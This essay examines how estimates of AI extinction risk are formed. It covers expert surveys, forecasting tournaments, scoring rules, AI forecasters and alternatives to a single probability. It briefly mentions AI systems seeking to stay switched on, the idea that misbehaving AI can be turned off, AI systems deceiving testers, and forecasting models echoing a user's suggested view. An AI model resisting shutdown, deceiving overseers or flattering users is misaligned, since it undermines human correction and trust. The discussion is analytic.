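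The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew this idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Experts were also asked about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

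Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, many experts underestimate the risk because they have never met the arguments for it. But worry may also lead people to study the subject, as it may have for the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about it. The correlation between familiarity and worry also doesn't show whether the worry is justified. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely than others to believe in it, just as people who know the vocabulary of epidemiology may worry more about pandemics, but only the second group has good reason for its view.

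The sample makes the selection explanation more likely. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. They knew the concepts and were far more worried than the other respondents, so this small group may account for much of the correlation. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could also apply the knowledge explanation to them and say they are alarmed because they know too little about how today's systems work.

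Field's survey included a small experiment on whether ignorance of the arguments keeps experts calm. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance does keep experts calm, the warnings should have made their readers more concerned. The answers moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. Reading a short passage is also a weak test of what years of reading might do. A better test would be to offer a full course on AI safety to more people than it has room for, choose the students by lottery, and later compare their estimates with those of the people who weren't chosen.

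### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares were able to match survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of them, who had answered the same survey both times.

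Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards, and Kestin and Soares report the midpoints of these ranges, 50% and 70%. Comparing the medians makes the change look larger than it was. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards and 6 gave a lower one.

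Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show a trend.

The audience's starting estimate is better evidence of selection than the change in its estimate. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% in answer to nearly the same question, a tenth of what this audience gave before Soares spoke. Some of the gap may reflect the answer format, two more years of progress in AI, or the assumption that nobody would interfere with the companies. But much of it is probably due to who chooses to spend an evening on a book with that title. The invitation to the AI Impacts survey, by contrast,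 didn't mention risk.

The rise in estimates is harder to interpret. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares was also a co-author of the study, so he had an interest in how it turned out. Even a perfect version of the experiment would show only that a talk can change people's minds, whether because they learned something true or because the speaker was persuasive. An equally persuasive speaker who thought the risk was negligible might have lowered the same audience's estimates.

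### From a bias to a correction

To correct an estimate of p(doom) for bias, we need to know the direction of the error and its size in percentage points. Experiments on biases measure other things, such as the dollar value people put on a lottery ticket or how keen they are to watch football in the cold, and we can't convert those results into percentage points of p(doom).

Averaging many people's estimates cancels out most of their independent errors, but not a bias they all share. The 1,321 researchers who answered the AI Impacts question that Kauk later gave to language models had an average answer of 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Chance variation in that average is therefore only about 23/√1,321, or 0.6 points. But if the researchers all share a bias that adds 10 points to their answers, the average is 10 points too high however many of them there are.

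Several biases may also act on the same person. Suppose that someone has a p(doom) of 10%, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Selection and group loyalty may have multiplied those odds, while optimism and the illusion of control may have divided them. This is what the estimate becomes after undoing biases of various imaginary sizes:

| Bias pushing the odds up | Bias pushing the odds down | Corrected estimate |
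|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 | None | 2% |
| Factor of 5 | Factor of 2 | 4% |
| Factor of 5 | Factor of 5 | 10% |
| Factor of 2 | Factor of 5 | 22% |
| None | Factor of 5 | 36% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's list supports the first column and Critch's supports the second, but neither provides a single factor. Someone who has read only one list will correct their estimate in only one direction.

Researchers could measure some of these effects on AI estimates directly. AI Impacts has considered paying some people much more than $50 to take part in its survey. Suppose it paid enough to get an answer from nearly everyone, and the median fell from 5% to 2%. That would show how much selection had distorted the survey's results about what AI researchers believe. Researchers would still need arguments about AI to find out whether 2% is closer to the real risk than 5%.

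## Do forecasting skill and debate correct the errors?

Researchers can consult people with good forecasting records or have people who disagree debate each other, even if nobody can subtract the biases from p(doom). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 did both. It produced the estimates of 3% and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI before 2100, and some of its shorter-term questions now have answers.

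### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered questions about the next few years and about human extinction, which the organisers defined to include a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

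Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed and revised them in teams, and wrote up each team's main arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

The organisers could not easily reward accuracy on long-range questions, such as those that will be settled in 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. If everyone works hard, and hard work leads towards the truth, the best guess at other people's answers is the true answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for AI, where evidence is so scarce that more effort may not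 bring anyone closer to the truth.

Karger and colleagues report that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule, since people who hear the same arguments should usually move closer to agreement. It is less puzzling if people were looking for support for their existing beliefs, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody could prove them wrong for decades.

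Two findings fit this explanation. The participants most convinced of the risk from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding also has an explanation that doesn't involve bias. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s could reasonably forecast an ordinary 2024 and an unusual 2100. The second is harder to explain without bias, because the organisers could compare each guess with what people said. But it shows only that these participants misjudged other people's opinions, perhaps because they work among worried colleagues, and not that they misjudged AI. The sceptics hardly changed their minds either, so they may have been looking for confirmation just as much.

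Participants who were better at predicting others' opinions tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. If this skill carries over to predicting the future, that favours the lower estimates. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Many of them had discussed forecasts together for years, so they may have known their friends' opinions better without knowing more about AI.

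The tournament's background material on AI also gave all participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median ended up close to 5%, and the superforecasters' median was far below it. If the list acted as an anchor, it did not influence both groups equally.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, more debate about AI alone is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

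### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the two groups' forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests, and both groups underestimated how fast it would improve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
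|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

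Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

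Narayanan and Kapoor had advised readers who give any weight to the tournament's estimates of AI risk to prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters predict better than specialists. The scores don't support that preference, since the specialists were more accurate on the AI questions.

Likelihood ratios measure how much closer the experts' forecasts were. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results lie between 2.2 and 3.5. The four results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models produced all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of only two to four. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the factor would be about 65.

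Someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

Faster progress should still matter to anyone who thought the risk was low because the technology was far off. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI capable of replacing human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the tournament's because some people skipped this survey. The comparison is rough, because the new question covered extinction from any cause. But the experts' median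 was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the same date. Superforecasters who now think they underestimated the speed of AI progress therefore have a reason to raise their estimates, but not necessarily to adopt the experts'.

The underestimates have continued. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

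Some forecasting researchers see no special problem in these errors. Even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised, and because AI's abilities tend to improve together, one misjudgement about the pace of progress can look like many separate errors. Others suspect that the usual method is at fault. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. This protects them from believing exciting stories too readily, but it also makes them slow to recognise the change if AI is advancing faster than anything in the historical record.

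More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### How to score a probability

A forecast of 2.3% doesn't say that something won't happen, so one surprise can't prove it wrong. Researchers therefore give each forecast a score and compare averages over many questions. They mostly use two formulas. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

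Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

As written here, lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach gold level, so the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.977², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.914², or 0.84. Their logarithmic scores are 3.77 and 2.45, respectively. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored only slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007.

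Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and its slope as *p* changes is 2(*p* − *q*). The expected score is therefore lowest, which is best, when *p* equals *q*, and it gets worse as *p* moves away from *q* in either direction.

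Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster gives 0% to an event that happens. That forecast gets a Brier score of 1, which later good forecasts can offset, but its logarithmic score is infinite, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the other forecasts are.

### Would anyone notice an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't be used to tell whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The first might have the better record on elections and wars and still overestimate every tiny risk ten-thousandfold. When a rare event doesn't happen, which is nearly always, the Brier score penalty for a 1% forecast is only 0.0001.

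They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the exact chance of every event. These chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F reports each one exactly, while G never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make for there to be a 95% chance that F's average score is better.

Only one event in a hundred has a true chance below the 1% floor (ε = 0.01), and on those G's disadvantage is tiny. Averaged over all events, it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, on the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or 0.0000003, on the Brier score. Luck matters far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck shifts an average over *N* events by roughly √(0.1/*N*). For F's advantage to stand out from luck, *N* has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million events) with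 the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion events) with the Brier score.

But these figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so one of them may simply get luckier questions. In a tournament, people usually answer the same ones. F and G then get identical scores on 99% of the questions, and most of the luck cancels. What remains is luck on the rare events, which gives the difference between their logarithmic scores a variance of about ε²/4 per question. A 95% chance of success requires an average advantage 1.645 times as large as its standard deviation, so

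*N* ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

With the Brier score, the variance is about ε⁴/3, and the same calculation gives roughly 81,000.

| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100,000,000 | about 110,000 |
| Brier | about 1,000,000,000,000 | about 80,000 |

Using shared questions reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about a thousand for the logarithmic score and more than ten million for the Brier score. The number is still far larger than in any tournament. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, so reaching even 80,000 would take more than 400 tournaments of that size. Of 108,000 questions, about 1,080 would concern events with a true chance below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. With so few, the calculation is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

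Researchers could detect a systematic overestimate of rare events by asking forecasters only about such events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one could detect this bias from the record, but in their example few of the questions are about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and the forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions can therefore expose someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Exposing a forecaster who says 0.01% would take about 30,000 questions. The questions would have to be about events such as coups or dam failures, so applying the results to AI raises the reference-class problem again.

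Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules push estimates up. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster risks a huge penalty for guessing too low but loses almost nothing for guessing too high, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should choose the upper end of the plausible range. In a footnote, they make the more careful claim that the best choice is the average of that range. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the true chance is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 5%. The weighted average is about 0.5%, fifty times the value they think most likely. But the rules of probability also require them to believe 0.5%, so reporting it is not an exaggeration. In any case, the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, so participants faced no such penalty there.

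Forecasters who underestimate a risk are also penalized only if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives one in a million to events that really have a one in 1,000 chance. If all 38 resolved questions had been about such events, there would have been a 96% chance that none of them happened, and the forecaster would then have scored better than someone who gave the correct figure. Short records of rare events usually favor the lowest forecasts, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to score the forecasts. Good scores on ordinary questions therefore can't show whether 0.38% is too high or too low.

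### Do AI forecasters escape the biases?

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, and they have no career or reputation to protect. They have also become very good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

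The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test. It adds that the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them. AI systems also took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

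Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves. In its example, superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts about the US Federal Reserve when there was no real signal, and they turned out to be right. One example can't show that AI systems generally do worse in such cases.

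All of these contests use questions that resolve within months. In the spring, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. AI forecasters have no comparable record on events decades away. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI systems, like the best human forecasters, have kept underestimating how fast AI would advance.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from testing six language models on questions based on 4,760 real scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026. The models were good at choosing which method would lead to an advance, but did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether the advance would happen at all. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also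 overconfident. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores may no longer reflect the best that AI can do.

All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months. It predicted that one finding about opioids would come in November 2029, but researchers published it in December 2025. The choice of questions probably explains part of this apparent bias towards slow progress. The test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it left out errors where a model predicted an advance for 2025 that still hasn't happened. A forecaster whose dates were right on average over all research would therefore still predict dates that were too late on this sample.

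AI systems can also break the rules of probability, and familiar tests may hide this. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that makes quick choices and attaches probabilities to them. On a classic conjunction problem like the one about Linda, it chose the right answer all 500 times. When they changed the details but kept the logic, it chose the wrong answer all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Over 30 such problems, it rated the conjunction as more likely in 54% of its answers.

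The classic problem has appeared in many books and articles, so Jev may have learned the answer without learning the rule. Imperatrice and colleagues don't test that explanation, but their results are reason enough to distrust a perfect score on textbook problems.

Jev was also prone to anchoring, though much less than people. The researchers described a shoplifting case and mentioned that someone had thrown two dice. Jev's average sentence was 0.3 months longer when the dice showed nine than when they showed three, compared with 2.5 months longer for experienced legal professionals in the original experiment. Jev is built for fast decisions and doesn't match superforecasters, so the systems that do may not share its errors. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the leading AI forecasting companies, says that such systems still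 sometimes misapply probability and trust their own reasoning too much.

An AI system's estimate of AI risk may also follow the view its user suggests. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a forecasting system is asked to assume that AI will advance very quickly, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what the assumption implies. Its answers then can't be used to check whether worried people have reasoned correctly. Without such an instruction, a model may base its estimate on what people have published, as Kauk suspected of the language models whose median p(doom) was 10%.

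AI systems offer one way to study long-range forecasting that human forecasters can't. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and asking it to forecast them. Researchers could then score forecasts made decades ahead without waiting decades for the results. This would test long-range skill much better than any existing test, but it would include no cases of human extinction.

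## Should an unprecedented risk be given a single number?

No test of forecasters can yet show whether 0.38% or 10% is closer to the real risk of extinction from AI, but governments still have to decide what to do about AI. Some critics think officials should disregard such probabilities. Others would keep the number but add information about the evidence behind it, or change how experts arrive at it.

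### The argument from legitimacy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to researchers who forecast extinction, or to companies that use the forecasts for their own decisions. They object to governments using them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, which must not depend on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
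2. A probability can provide that justification only if it rests on past cases, a trusted theory or a forecaster's proven judgement.
3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction from AI.
4. No theory of AI is good enough to derive the probability.
5. Good judgement about other events is no evidence of good judgement about this one.

If all five hold, no p(doom), however high, can justify restrictions on AI. One such restriction is a limit on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It would burden people and companies to reduce a risk that many of them don't believe in. The choice of number also matters a great deal. A 1% risk of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. An official who accepted the 1% figure and compared expected costs would soon consider drastic measures, such as stopping AI development.

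Researchers can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an asteroid impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Theories about AI are much less complete. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human brain performs to predict when machines will match it. Even if they are right, their estimate does not show whether people would lose control of such machines.

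Even if the argument is right, the risk may still be large, and restrictions may be justified on other grounds. The biologists who agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA in the 1970s could justify caution by describing how an accident might happen, without a p(doom). A government could likewise justify restrictions on AI by citing experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies would raise it. The essay recommends policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether those policies would also be good if the risk is high.

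### Deciding without a number

Katja Grace thinks there is no alternative to guessing. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that anyone who chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is acting on a guess about its benefits and harms, even if they never state that guess. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. But she regards her survey's figures as rough estimates that should usually lead to more careful analysis, not direct action.

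Simple arithmetic supports her main point. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of catastrophe, and a minister considers its drawbacks as bad as one extra percentage point of that risk. The rule lowers a risk of *p* by *p*/2, so it is worth adopting if *p* is above 2%. A minister who rejects the rule on these grounds has acted as if the risk were below 2%, even if she refuses to name a figure.

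Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still insist that the minister owes the public an explanation. But people who believe the risk is 10% could make the same demand if she does nothing, because her decision, based on a belief they reject, exposes them to danger. Better forecasts won't settle whether a state must justify the risks it permits as fully as the freedoms it removes, because that is a question of political philosophy.

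The minister's calculation also depends on how much the rule would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from p(doom) alone. Another reader of the essay used asteroids as an example. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. Similarly, two forecasters may both have a p(doom) of 1%, one because she expects strict regulation and the other because he thinks AI is harmless, and they would give the minister opposite advice.

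A member of staff at Metaculus defended p(doom) on the grounds that people can be held to account for probabilities. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 45% that day, up from 34% in mid-December, and at 70% two weeks later. Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could see from the numbers that the forecasters were becoming more worried, and could later check how good the forecasts had been.

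Verbal estimates can also mislead the people who rely on them. Mellers and colleagues describe how, in 1961, America's joint chiefs of staff thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly understood something more encouraging. In research on how people interpret such phrases, the middle half of interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

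Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. The Metaculus employee imagined someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. The employee presumably didn't intend the contradiction, but nobody could have found it if the imagined person had only called the risk "negligible".

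Forecasters are easier to hold accountable for predictions about earlier, observable events than for predictions about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such events if the outcome is clear and matters. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Both sides see a use for forecasts of AI progress, but they disagree about whether a probability of extinction adds anything useful.

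### Do the last digits contain information?

Rounding might seem an easy way to avoid false precision. American intelligence analysts use a seven-category scale, from "remote" to "almost certainly", and an official document from 2007 warned that precise numbers would suggest more rigour than analysts intended.

The geopolitical forecasting tournaments of 2011–2015 made it possible to test how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded. Mellers and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 people. Jeffrey Friedman and his co-authors replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts. If the last digits had been noise, rounding should not have worsened the scores.

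| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Increase with seven unequal categories | Increase with seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The increase for untrained individuals with equal categories could be due to chance, but the other increases were statistically significant. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy, so their exact figures evidently contained information. Forecasters who benefited from finer distinctions tended to have more training and practice, but they weren't noticeably better educated or more skilled with numbers.

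In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis argues that ordinary forecasters probably also lose a little accuracy when they round to the nearest 10%, even though the studies found no significant loss. A small loss is hard to detect in forecasts that weren't very accurate to begin with. He thinks intermediate figures often make sense, so someone who can't decide between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10% might reasonably say 12%. Rounding can also distort later calculations, since multiplying by 10% instead of 12% makes the result a sixth too small.

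This evidence may not apply well to AI catastrophe. Forecasters in the tournaments answered questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, and they could learn from the results. Rounding barely reduced the accuracy of untrained people's forecasts, presumably because those forecasts contained less information. No one has demonstrated any skill at forecasting extinction, so the last digits of a p(doom) may contain even less information. Mellers and colleagues themselves caution that findings from one field may not carry over to another.

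Even so, coarse rounding would work poorly for p(doom), because most of the categories cover probabilities far above the ones in dispute. If seven categories are equally wide, the lowest runs from 0% to 14.3%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both become its midpoint, 7.1%. Rounding to the nearest 10% would turn both into zero. Someone who distrusts the second decimal place in 0.38% could write 0.4%, which keeps the eightfold difference between the groups almost intact.

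The tournaments also don't answer the main complaint about false precision. Friedman and his co-authors measured how accurate forecasts were, but critics of p(doom) worry about what readers infer from them. An exact figure can be slightly more accurate than a round one and still mislead readers about how much evidence there is.

### How far would the estimate move?

Lewis would keep the exact figure and also state its resilience, meaning how much it would probably change with more evidence or thought. For example, a forecaster might give a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, and add that five more hours of work would probably change the figure by six percentage points. She could also give a range for what she thinks a group of superforecasters would say.

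The rules of probability limit what she can expect to learn. The average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, has to equal her present estimate. Otherwise she should change it now. Suppose her p(doom) is 10%, and she expects a year of research to leave her at either 2% or 40%. If *q* is the chance that she ends up at 40%, then

0.40*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*) = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.21

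She therefore sees a 79% chance that research will make her much less worried, but 10% is still the right figure for her to give today. A colleague who expects to end up at either 9% or 11% would also say 10%. She has a strong reason to do the research before making an expensive decision and her colleague has very little, but someone who hears only "10%" from each of them wouldn't know this.

Lewis admits that stating an estimate's resilience takes more words and often isn't worth it. A person going into town can say "back in a quarter of an hour" without explaining how much an hour's thought would change the estimate. He thinks it is worthwhile for important figures, such as how many deaths a costly policy would prevent. Forecasters can also check some statements of resilience by comparing how far their estimates moved with how far they had expected them to move.

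Nobody appears to have tested whether statements of resilience help readers judge an AI risk. The surveys summarised on LessWrong give some reason to hope that they do, but a statement can only help readers if the press repeats it, and press reports often left out even Hinton's two-word warning.

### Two numbers for one risk

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a larger change, which is to add two measures from a mathematical theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer published in 1976. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Probability handles randomness well, such as which side of a die will land face up. But Lohn thinks that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the die's sides.

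If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of the six sides has a star. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is therefore 1/6. The two blank sides can't show a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

To apply this to AI, an expert divides 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

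Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Here are the results for the die and for two imaginary experts:

| Case | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert without ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

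Two experts could both report a p(doom) of 25% even if one treats catastrophe like a lottery with known odds and the other has almost no evidence either way. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

The answers might show where people disagree. Lohn puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics were about 50% certain that no catastrophe will happen and the concerned group only 0.15% certain. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe. This is only a mathematical possibility, and the reasons the two groups gave suggest that they also disagreed about the case for it.

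Lohn's formula for probability leaves out ignorance, and other reasonable assumptions give different results. If each hidden side of the die is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the probability of a star is (1 + 1.5)/6, or 42%. Laplace's rule gives each hidden side a 2/5 chance of being a star, which makes the total 37%. The estimate of the expert with great ignorance is even more sensitive to such choices. Splitting the ignorance evenly would raise the probability from 25% to about 50%, and increasing *C* from 0.001 to 0.002 would raise it to 40% under Lohn's own formula. Reporting all three numbers at least lets readers see how unstable a p(doom) of 25% is when it is based on so little evidence.

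Combining experts' judgments is harder still. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and its Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to safety, the result depends on the combination rule. The chance that both are right about catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, the chance that both are right about safety is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, and the remaining 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other two figures to total 100%, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

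Discarding conflict can produce absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%. Lohn accepts that the rules can lead to paradoxes and that no single rule is always best.

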